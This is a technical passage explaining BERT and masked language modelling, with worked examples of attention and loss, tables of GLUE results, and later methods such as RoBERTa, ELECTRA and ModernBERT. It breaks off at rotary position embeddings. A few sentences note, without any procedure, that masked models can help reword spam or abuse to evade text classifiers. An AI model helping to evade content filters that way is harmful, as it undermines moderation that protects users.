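# BERT and masked language modelling: how bidirectional encoders are trained, used as text classifiers, and misused against them

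## Background: text classification, tokens and transformers

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid some of the words in a large body of English text and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Anyone can download the resulting weights and train them a little further on labelled examples of one task to get a program that sorts texts into categories. For several years this was the usual way to build such a program. A model that predicts which words fit a gap can also help someone reword a spam message or an abusive post until a filter lets it through.

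The ideas behind BERT date from roughly 2013 to 2018. Tokens, embeddings and attention are still in daily use, but the systems that came just before BERT are now of historical interest.

### Text classification and how to score it

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels a news story as sport, politics or business. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives examples from current software, such as deciding whether to flag an email as spam, rating the urgency of a support ticket from one to five, and judging whether a machine-written reply is safe to display.

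In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes a pair that shows why the order of the sentences matters. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight.

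Programmers can write classification rules by hand, such as calling a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front, but such rules break easily. The more common method is supervised learning, in which people label example texts and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights to make its outputs match the labels. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a film review with six hand-chosen features, including the counts of positive words (three) and negative words (two). The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, 2.5 for the positive words and −5.0 for the negative ones, and adds everything up to get 0.833.

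That total is a logit, a label's raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the logits of all the labels into probabilities that add up to one: softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With a logit of 0.833 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the review has a 70% probability of being positive. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Here the loss is about 0.36 if the review is positive and about 1.2 if it is negative. Training lowers the average loss over the labelled examples. Language models train on the same loss, because predicting a word is also classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels.

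Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. Developers measure it on texts not used in training, since a large model can fit the quirks of its training examples and still fail on new ones. Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, 63% of the pairs differ in meaning, so a classifier that always outputs "different" is 63% accurate. Researchers therefore also report F1, which is zero for this classifier. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs labelled "same" that really are the same) and recall (the share of truly matching pairs that the classifier finds).

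GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English tasks that was the common benchmark when BERT appeared. Wang and colleagues took all nine from existing datasets and deliberately included some with very little training data, on which a system would do well only if it used knowledge learned elsewhere. Teams uploaded their systems' outputs to a website, which scored each task and averaged the scores.

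| Group | Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation (0 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
| Single sentence | SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | Accuracy |
| Similarity and paraphrase | MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
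| Similarity and paraphrase | QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| Similarity and paraphrase | STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Correlation with human scores |
| Inference | MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 393,000 | Accuracy |
| Inference | QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | Accuracy |
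| Inference | RTE | Entailment or not? | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| Inference | WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with a name in place of the pronoun? | 634 | Accuracy |

STS-B is the only one of these tasks whose output is a number on a scale rather than a label. Later papers often use SST-2 and MNLI as tests of new encoders and as targets for attacks.

### Tokens and embeddings

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Whole words make poor tokens because the vocabulary becomes enormous and a word absent from the training text has no entry. Single characters avoid both problems but produce very long sequences of units that mean little by themselves. BERT uses a compromise called WordPiece, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rare words into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models*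 (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which WordPiece keeps the ordinary words whole and splits the city's name into "Lei" and "##den". The two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. A misspelt word is usually split too, into pieces that may have little to do with the intended word.

The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, this vector has 768 entries. BERT adds two more vectors to it. One encodes the token's position, because the attention computation by itself does not account for word order, and the other marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to.

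### Self-attention, with a worked example

At this stage, apart from information about its position, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. Self-attention then mixes information from the rest of the text into each vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translation system built around self-attention and named the design the transformer.

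The computation runs as follows. From each token's vector the model derives three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three matrices of learned weights. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key (multiply matching entries, then add). It divides each result by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax. The outputs of softmax are weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. For all tokens at once:

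Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Vectors with many components tend to produce large dot products. Without the division, softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one token, which would leave almost no gradient to learn from.

Suppose the text is "the bank lends", vectors have two entries, and in the value vectors the first entry stands for money and the second for rivers. Let the query of "bank" be (1, 2).

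| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with (1, 2) | Divided by √2 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| bank | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 |
| lends | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.045 × (0, 0) + 0.187 × (1, 1) + 0.768 × (4, 0), or about (3.26, 0.19). It began as (1, 1), an even mixture of the two senses, and now points almost entirely towards money because "lends" received most of the weight.

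In a real model, the entries are all learned in training and have no such simple meaning. BERT-base runs 12 of these computations in parallel in every layer. Each has its own matrices, so they can pick up different relations between words, such as between a verb and its subject or a pronoun and the person it refers to. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. BERT-base has 12 such layers and 110 million weights, while BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million weights.

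### Encoders and causal language models

If "bank" can draw only on itself and the words before it, "lends" drops out. Softmax then divides the weight between "the" (0.196) and "bank" (0.804), and the new vector is about (0.80, 0.80), with equal river and money components.

The two kinds of transformer that matter here differ in architecture only in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder, every token can attend to all the others, left and right, and the network outputs one vector per token. In a causal language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next token. Programmers impose this restriction by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero. An encoder omits this step and otherwise computes attention in the same way, as *Masked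 Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains. Engineers also call this step "masking", but it is unrelated to the hiding of words in BERT's training.

Vaswani and colleagues used both kinds in one system, an encoder to read the source sentence and a left-to-right decoder to write the translation. The decoder can use only the words to the left because those to the right have not been written yet, but a classifier doesn't need this restriction because it has the whole text from the start. How much the restriction matters depends on the text. In "the swimmer sat on the river bank", the word that settles the meaning of "bank" comes before it, so a causal model can use it. In "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money", the clues all come after. A causal model can still classify the sentence, because its last token has access to everything before it, but its vector for "bank" cannot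 include information from "money".

### What came before BERT

In the mid-2010s most language systems started from fixed word vectors. The best-known method, word2vec (2013), trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, so that words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Each word gets only one vector, so the vector for "bank" combines the meanings of a riverbank and a financial institution.

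Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, replaced the fixed vectors with ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which computes a token's vector from the sentence around it. ELMo uses LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. One stack of LSTMs runs left to right and predicts the next token; another runs right to left and predicts the previous one. Peters and colleagues trained the two directions jointly on about 30 million sentences, with shared input and output layers, so Devlin and colleagues' description of them as independently trained is slightly inaccurate. But each direction had its own LSTM weights and did not use the other's half of the sentence. ELMo places the two resulting vectors side by side, so no layer combines information from words on the left with information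 from words on the right.

To use ELMo, Peters and colleagues froze its weights and fed its vectors into a separate network for each task, which learned how much weight to give each ELMo layer. This improved the existing system on all six tasks they tried. On a version of the film-review task with five grades of sentiment, for example, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.7%. However, somebody still had to design a specialised network for each task.

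The first GPT, from OpenAI, removed most of that work. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a twelve-layer causal transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then continued training the same weights on each task's labelled examples, with one new output layer on top. Three passes over the examples were enough in most cases. The model scored 72.8 on GLUE, against 68.9 for the best earlier system, which used ELMo. On RTE, the inference task with only 2,500 training pairs, it scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an older LSTM system. The model read text from left to right, so for sentence similarity, where neither sentence naturally comes first, Radford and colleagues had to run each pair through it in both orders and add the results.

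Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as this GPT so that they could compare the two. Averaged over eight GLUE tasks (they left out WNLI as faulty), a system built on ELMo scored 71.0, GPT 75.1 and BERT-base 79.6. BERT-base beat GPT by ten points on RTE and by about two on SST-2. Devlin and colleagues stress that the two architectures are nearly identical apart from the restriction on attention. However, BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, roughly four times as much text as the book collection used to train GPT, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the words on the right.

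These scores date from 2018. Encoders released in 2019 surpassed them, and causal models have since taken over most of the field. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), now covers causal transformers in the first volume and masked language models in the second.

BERT removes GPT's restriction on attention, so every token can attend to every other. This makes next-word prediction useless for training, because the next word is already in the input. Devlin and colleagues instead hid some of the tokens and trained the network to predict them.

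## How masked language modelling trains an encoder

This training method is called masked language modelling (MLM). It is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Wilson Taylor proposed the exercise for human readers in 1953, calling it the "cloze procedure", to measure how readable a text is. Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, Google's announcement of the release, describe BERT as the first successful use of the idea to pretrain a deep network.

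### Why next-word prediction does not work

An encoder trained on next-word prediction could bring its training loss close to zero by copying the next token from its input, without learning anything about language.

Without masking, an encoder could predict each token at its own position only if that position were blocked from using its own token, and this would work only in a network with one layer. Take the token "bank" in the sentence "I accessed the bank account". In the first layer, the vector at that position draws only on "I", "accessed", "the" and "account". But in the same layer the position of "account" attends to "bank", so the new vector for "account" carries information about "bank". In the second layer, the "bank" position attends to "account" and receives that information. Devlin and Chang describe this as a word indirectly being able to "see itself". In BERT-base, which has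 twelve layers, this would happen from the second layer onward.

Devlin and colleagues prevent the encoder from seeing the token it has to predict by removing that token from the input. *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a more complex encoder that leaves the input intact and blocks each position from attending to itself. A mechanism called input isolation keeps the block effective when layers are stacked, so the encoder can predict every token at once. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats next-word prediction as a special case of masked language modelling in which everything to the right of the context is masked.

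### Building a training example

The procedure for one training input runs as follows.

1. The program takes two spans of text from the corpus. Devlin and colleagues call them sentences, though most are much longer than one sentence. Together they fill at most 512 tokens.
2. It puts a special token, [CLS], at the start and a separator token after each span. The encoder's output at [CLS] will serve as the summary of the whole input.
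3. It picks 15% of the positions at random. It never picks special tokens, as the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *The Dataset for Pretraining BERT* explains.
4. At 80% of the chosen positions, it replaces the token with another special token, [MASK]. At 10% it substitutes a random token from the vocabulary, and at the last 10% it leaves the original in place.
5. The encoder adds up the token, position and segment (first or second span) embeddings of the altered text and passes the sums through all its layers.
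6. At each chosen position, an output layer with a softmax turns the final vector into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The training program computes the loss from the probability of the original token and adjusts the weights.

Devlin and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with the sentence "my dog is hairy", in which the program has chosen the last token. The encoder receives "my dog is [MASK]" 80% of the time, "my dog is apple" 10% of the time and the unchanged sentence 10% of the time. The correct answer is "hairy" in all three cases.

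In a full input of 512 tokens, 15% is about 77 positions. About 61 of them hold [MASK], 8 hold a random token and 8 hold the original. The other 435 positions provide context but add nothing to the loss. An input of 128 tokens, the length BERT used for most of its training, has about 19 chosen positions.

The choice of which tokens to mask ignores word boundaries. *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the notes that accompany Google's BERT code, includes an example in which the name "Philammon" splits into "phil", "##am" and "##mon" and the program masks only the middle piece. The model can easily predict that piece from the rest of the name.

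The 80/10/10 rule is meant to make pretraining resemble later use. A classifier never receives [MASK] in its input, so an encoder that had learned to compute useful vectors only at [MASK] would start fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Under the rule, when a chosen position shows an ordinary token, that token is the original only half the time, and nothing in the input marks the position as chosen. The encoder therefore has to use context to compute the vector at every position. The random tokens make up only 1.5% of the input, which Devlin and colleagues judged too few to do harm. The rule also lets the finished model rank the words that would fit at a position where the original word is still visible, and some attacks on classifiers use this ability.

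To test the rule, Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT with six mixtures. They measured accuracy on MNLI, the large inference task in GLUE, and scores on labelling names of people, places and organisations. For the name task, they tried both fine-tuning and freezing the encoder's weights. They expected the mixture to matter more with frozen weights, since the encoder then cannot adjust to text without [MASK].

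| What stands at the chosen positions | Names, frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] at 80%, original token at 20% | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| Always [MASK] | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| [MASK] at 80%, original at 10%, random token at 10% (BERT) | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| [MASK] at 80%, random token at 20% | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| Random token at 80%, original at 20% | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
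| Always a random token | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

After fine-tuning, the six mixtures' scores differ by at most 0.8 points on MNLI and 0.6 on named-entity recognition, and BERT's own mixture is only third on MNLI. The clearest effect appears with frozen weights, where always using [MASK] lowers the score by 0.9 points, as Devlin and colleagues predicted. They describe using only random tokens as much worse than their own mixture, but the gap is at most 0.6 points. BERT-base scores 84.2 on MNLI in this table and 84.4 in the same paper's comparison of training objectives, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. All six mixtures choose 15% of positions, a share that later researchers varied.

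### The loss

The loss for one input is the average cross-entropy over the chosen positions:

L_MLM = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃)

M is the set of chosen positions and |M| is its size. xᵢ is the original token at position i, x̃ is the altered text, and p is the probability the network gives to the original token.

Suppose the input is "my dog is [MASK]" and the network gives the hidden word, "hairy", a probability of 0.05. The loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.6. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over all 30,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.3. If the program had also hidden "dog", and the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.10 and "hairy" 0.05, the loss for "dog" would be 2.3 and the average over the two masked positions would be 2.65.

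Only the original word counts as correct. "My dog is cute" is a good sentence, but when another word is hidden, putting probability on "cute" does nothing to reduce the loss. Over billions of words, however, "cute" is sometimes the hidden word in a similar context, and the average loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability that matches how often it appears there. The encoder therefore learns to rank the words that fit a gap.

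The formula scores each blank separately. *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (2020) points out that this treats the hidden tokens as independent. Given "she flew to [MASK] [MASK]", a network might split the probability evenly between "new" and "los" for the first blank, and between "york" and "angeles" for the second. Each prediction is sensible on its own, but "new angeles" gets as much probability as "new york". This doesn't harm a classifier, which needs only the vectors, but it is one reason why masked models are worse than causal ones at writing text.

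Devlin and colleagues report the loss on held-out text as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A three-layer version of BERT reached 5.84, equivalent to giving every hidden token a probability of 17%. BERT-base reached 3.99 (25%) and BERT-large 3.23 (31%). The models with lower perplexity were also more accurate on MNLI after fine-tuning, with 77.9% for the three-layer version, 84.4% for BERT-base and 86.6% for BERT-large.

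A causal model gets a training signal from every token, while a masked model gets one from only 15% of them. Devlin and colleagues therefore expected masked language modelling to need more training steps. They found that it converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but overtook it on MNLI almost immediately. Replaced token detection, a later method, gets a signal from every token.

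In a larger comparison, causal training kept its early lead for longer. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, used causal and masked training on the same text for models with 610 million weights. After 5,000 of 42,000 steps, the causal model scored 66.8% on MNLI and the masked model 56.9%. By 10,000 steps the masked model led by 73.4% to 69.8%, and it stayed ahead.

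### Next sentence prediction

BERT has a second training task, which uses the two spans in each input. Half the time, the second span is the text that followed the first in the original document, and otherwise it is a random span from elsewhere in the corpus. A small classifier takes the [CLS] vector and labels the pair "next" or "not next". In Google's example, "he bought a gallon of milk" is a true continuation of "the man went to the store", and "penguins are flightless" is a random span.

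Devlin and colleagues added this task because question answering and inference depend on how two texts relate, which filling in blanks does not directly train. The total loss is the sum of the two parts:

L = L_MLM + L_NSP

L_NSP is the cross-entropy of the next-sentence classifier. Assigning 50% probability to each answer gives a loss of 0.69, and the finished model was right 97–98% of the time. The task is probably easy because a random span usually has a different subject, so the model can often tell from the vocabulary alone. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, since pretraining shapes it only for next-sentence prediction.

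Training BERT without next sentence prediction lowered its accuracy on QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) from 88.4% to 84.9%. On the other four tasks tested, the drop was 0.6 points or less. Most later encoders omit next sentence prediction.

### Corpus, steps and hardware

BERT-base and BERT-large had the same pretraining, on a corpus of 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, without its lists, tables and headings. Devlin and colleagues stress that the corpus must keep whole documents together, because long passages can't be sampled from shuffled sentences.

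Each training step used a batch of 256 inputs, and the run lasted a million steps. Devlin and colleagues describe this as about 40 passes over the corpus, which assumes 512 tokens in every input. But they used inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps to save time, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. They used 512 tokens only for the last 10%, to train the embeddings of the later positions. If the batch stayed at 256 inputs throughout, the run processed about 43 billion tokens, or at most 13 passes.

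Pretraining took four days for each model, using 16 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) for BERT-base and 64 for BERT-large. *Smaller BERT Models* estimates that pretraining BERT-base on a single cloud TPU takes about two weeks and costs about $500 at October 2018 prices. Fine-tuning on any task in the BERT paper takes at most an hour on the same hardware, so nearly all users download the pretrained checkpoint instead of pretraining their own.

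It is no longer possible to repeat BERT's original pretraining exactly, because the original training text is not available. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, rebuilt the corpus by the same method and pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They could not reproduce the original exactly with either one million or two million training steps. On most tasks the original's score fell within the range of the 25 new models, but it was higher than all of them on the Quora question pairs and lower than all of them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

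### Masked against left-to-right pretraining

Devlin and colleagues pretrained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same corpus as BERT, to separate the effect of bidirectionality from that of BERT's larger corpus. They left out next sentence prediction and kept the left-to-right restriction during fine-tuning. The fair comparison is with the masked model that was also trained without next sentence prediction.

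In SQuAD, the model receives a question and a Wikipedia passage and must mark where the answer starts and ends. Its F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

| Pretraining of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, with next sentence prediction | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
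| Left-to-right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left-to-right, with a two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

The masked model scores higher on every task. The gap is ten points on SQuAD, nine on MRPC (judging whether two news sentences mean the same thing), and only half a point on SST-2, the film-review task.

The left-to-right model does worse on SQuAD because it has to judge each word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer, and its vector for a word contains nothing about the words after it. Devlin and colleagues added an untrained two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right model, which could pass information back from the right. This raised its SQuAD score to 84.9, still three points behind the bidirectional model, and slightly lowered three of the four classification scores.

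For sentiment, the restriction does little harm because the classifier needs only one summary vector, which the last position can supply. The larger gap on MRPC is harder to explain. In a left-to-right model, the tokens of the first sentence in a pair cannot attend to the second, but this is also true for MNLI and QNLI, where the gaps are only 1.8 and 0.6 points. MRPC has only about a hundredth as many training pairs as MNLI, so the encoder's weaknesses may matter more when there are few labelled examples to compensate for them.

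*Smaller BERT Models* reports that accuracy on MRPC varies between 84% and 88% across repeated fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint. A nine-point difference is much larger than that variation. A half-point difference on SST-2 could be chance, since it amounts to four or five sentences in a development set of 872. Devlin and colleagues also compared only one pretrained model of each kind, and Sellam and colleagues argue that results from a single checkpoint support conclusions about that checkpoint but not about the method that produced it. A Stanford course handout lists the incompleteness of these tests first among BERT's known limitations.

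### Attention or objective?

The left-to-right model differs from BERT in two ways: its tokens attend only to the left, and it predicts the next token instead of a hidden one. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, training 24 models with between 125 million and 6.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each.

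To combine hidden-token prediction with left-to-right attention, they moved the hidden tokens to the end of the document and kept the embeddings of their original positions. A prediction could then draw on text from both sides of the gap, even though no token attended to anything on its right. For the opposite combination, they let the tokens in the first part of each document attend to one another freely and had the model predict the rest one token at a time. These are the average accuracies on six GLUE tasks for models of 355 million weights, about the size of BERT-large:

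| | Left-to-right attention | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 85.8 | 86.2 (first part of the text only) |
| Predict hidden tokens | 85.2 | 88.0 |

Hiding tokens without two-way attention gave a slightly worse result than ordinary next-word training, and two-way attention without hidden tokens gave a slightly better one. Using both gave a gain of about two points.

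The gain depends on model size as well as on the task. At 125 million weights, close to BERT-base, the masked model led by 2.7 points on MRPC rather than nine, and the causal model led by 0.4 on SST-2 and by 1.8 on RTE, a small inference task. At 6.7 billion weights, the masked model led by 5.1 points on MRPC and 6.5 on RTE, the two pair tasks with few labelled examples. It led by 1.1 on MNLI and QNLI and by only 0.1 on SST-2. The general pattern in Devlin and colleagues' test holds up, but the size of their MRPC gap seems partly due to chance in a single run.

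An encoder also needs to read in both directions at the same time. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) describes a BERT-style network trained to predict both the next token and the previous one, attending only leftward for the first and only rightward for the second. On GLUE, it scored higher on average than a network trained only left to right, but lower than one trained with MLM. This supports Devlin and colleagues' objection to ELMo's design, in which no layer combines the two sides.

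The more recent comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues shows the same contrast between tasks. With a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, the masked and causal models scored 92.9% and 92.5% on SST-2, a difference within the margin of error. On MNLI they scored 84.4% and 71.9%, and on SQuAD 79.9 and 70.5.

The MNLI gap of 12.5 points is much larger than the 1.8 points Artetxe and colleagues found at 1.3 billion weights. A likely reason is that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the left-to-right restriction from their causal models for fine-tuning, so these models had to start attending to later tokens while training on a small labelled dataset. When Artetxe and colleagues made the same switch at 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 79.0%. Devlin and colleagues also got worse results without the restriction, so they kept it.

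However, the switch doesn't always hurt. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, pretrained only with causal attention, did better on most GLUE tasks when fine-tuned with attention in both directions. The results might disagree because of differences in the amount of pretraining, the size of the model or how the summary vector is formed, but these experiments don't separate those factors.

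Causal models can also learn which words fit a gap. Artetxe and colleagues hid one word per document and had their models choose among 32 candidates supplied by a small masked model. At 125 million weights, the masked model picked the right word 71.0% of the time. The causal model, which scored the entire text once with each candidate in place, was right 69.8% of the time. At 6.7 billion weights, the masked model scored 78.7% and the causal model 78.0%. The masked model's practical advantage is speed, since it ranks the whole vocabulary in one run.

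The two kinds of training also work well in sequence. For the same total number of training steps, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results when the first quarter used next-word prediction and the rest used MLM than when all of them used MLM. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) applies the same order to existing masked encoders, with a period of causal (next-word) training before MLM resumes.

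## How the pretraining method has changed since 2018

The first large revision of BERT came nine months after the original and barely changed the network. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated the pretraining of BERT-base under varied conditions and concluded that Devlin and colleagues had trained it far too little. Later researchers changed the prediction task, the input length and the share of tokens masked. By 2026, some had trained encoders long enough to find the point where further training stops helping.

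### RoBERTa: the same network, trained longer

BERT's software selected the masked positions before training and saved ten differently masked copies of the text. Devlin and colleagues counted 40 passes over the corpus, which would mean the encoder was trained on each masked copy four times. Liu and colleagues instead drew new masks every time a text came up. At BERT's scale this made almost no difference, with accuracy falling from 84.3% to 84.0% on MNLI and rising from 92.5% to 92.9% on SST-2. They still adopted fresh masks, because repetition becomes a bigger problem in longer runs.

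Liu and colleagues also removed next sentence prediction and filled each input with consecutive sentences. MNLI accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.7%, and the F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the question-answering test in which some questions have no answer, rose from 78.7 to 79.1. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing next sentence prediction lowered the QNLI score by 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier test may have dropped only the loss term and still fed the encoder pairs of spans, half of them unrelated. This would give the encoder misleading context without training it to recognise the unrelated pairs.

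The largest change was in the amount of text. Liu and colleagues added news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a collection of stories, which expanded the corpus from 16 to more than 160 gigabytes. They also used batches of 8,000 inputs instead of 256. According to *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), the full run would take 1,024 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

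The best RoBERTa model scored 88.5 on the public GLUE leaderboard. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) later reported GLUE averages of 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 84.7 for BERT-base, and 88.9 and 85.2 for the large versions. BERT-base's 84.7 is not comparable with the 79.6 that Devlin and colleagues reported in 2018. Later results use accuracy instead of F1 on the Quora question pairs, which alone adds about 2.5 points to the average, and come from a wider search for good fine-tuning settings.

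### Replaced token detection

Masked language modelling computes a loss at only 15% of positions. ELECTRA, which Kevin Clark and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes one at every position. It is trained to predict whether each token belongs to the original text, rather than which word is missing. This method, called replaced token detection (RTD), needs two encoders.

1. The program picks positions and hides their tokens, as in BERT.
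2. A small encoder trained with MLM, the generator, computes a probability for every vocabulary token at each hidden position. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. The program puts the drawn tokens into the text, so no [MASK] remains.
4. A larger encoder, the discriminator, reads the altered text and gives each token a probability of being a replacement. If the generator happened to draw the original token, the correct answer is "original".

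Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, write the discriminator's loss as the average cross-entropy of these yes-or-no decisions:

L_RTD = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of tokens, yᵢ is 1 if token i is a replacement and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the discriminator's predicted probability that token i is a replacement.

In the earlier example, "my dog is hairy", the generator might replace the hidden last token with "cute". Suppose the discriminator then reads "my dog is cute" and gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.60 of having been replaced. Their losses are 0.02, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.51, which average 0.15. The discriminator can't be certain about "cute" because the word fits the sentence. It has to estimate how likely each word is in its context, compared with the near-synonyms a generator might have put there.

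ELECTRA trains the two encoders together by minimising a weighted sum of the generator's ordinary MLM loss and the discriminator's loss, L_RTD. The generator does not learn to fool the discriminator. Clark and colleagues recommended a generator between a quarter and half the size of the discriminator. Users fine-tune only the discriminator.

DeBERTa-v3, which He, Gao and Chen released in 2021, combines RTD with a different form of attention. BERT adds a position embedding to each token's embedding, so one vector encodes both the token's content and its position. DeBERTa keeps the two separate and computes each attention score as the sum of three terms. One compares the contents of the two tokens, and the other two relate each token's content to the distance between them. He, Gao and Chen also found that sharing one embedding table between the generator and discriminator hurt training, because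 the two losses pull the embeddings in different directions. DeBERTa-v3 still shares the table but blocks part of the gradient, so the two losses no longer update the same parameters.

DeBERTa-v3 scores 88.1 on GLUE in its base size and 91.4 in its large size, against 86.4 and 88.9 for RoBERTa. But it is slower: in Warner and colleagues' tests on one consumer graphics card, the base model processed 70,000 tokens a second, while RoBERTa-base processed 180,000.

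A good part of the GLUE advantage comes from CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. This is close to what a discriminator is trained to do on every token. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) took an encoder of 150 million weights pretrained with MLM and continued its training with RTD for 100 billion tokens. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while the average of the other GLUE tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7.

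Encoders trained with RTD have a weakness in retrieval, where a search program turns each query and document into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. BEIR, a common retrieval benchmark, scores the ranking of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 100. When Warner and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders for retrieval in the same way, DeBERTa-v3-base scored 20.2 and BERT-base 38.9.

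Shtopko and colleagues attribute the loss to the training objective. The discriminator outputs only one bit per token, so its last layer can discard the token's identity and context. An encoder trained with MLM has to predict the missing word, which keeps that information in the last layer. A study of ELECTRA by Rep and colleagues is consistent with this, as it found the damage mainly in the last layer. But when Warner and colleagues kept a separate vector for each token of a document instead of one for the whole, DeBERTa-v3-base scored 47.1, close to BERT-base's 49.0. The token vectors therefore still hold much of what retrieval needs, and most of the loss appears when they are compressed into one.

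### Longer inputs and trillions of tokens

BERT stores one learned vector for each of 512 positions, so it can't process more than 512 tokens at once. Longer documents have to be cut, and the classifier uses only the part that remains. Warner and colleagues' encoder, ModernBERT, accepts 8,192 tokens and uses two techniques that were already common in causal language models.

The first is rotary position embedding. The model divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, with R standing for rotation, the dot product becomes

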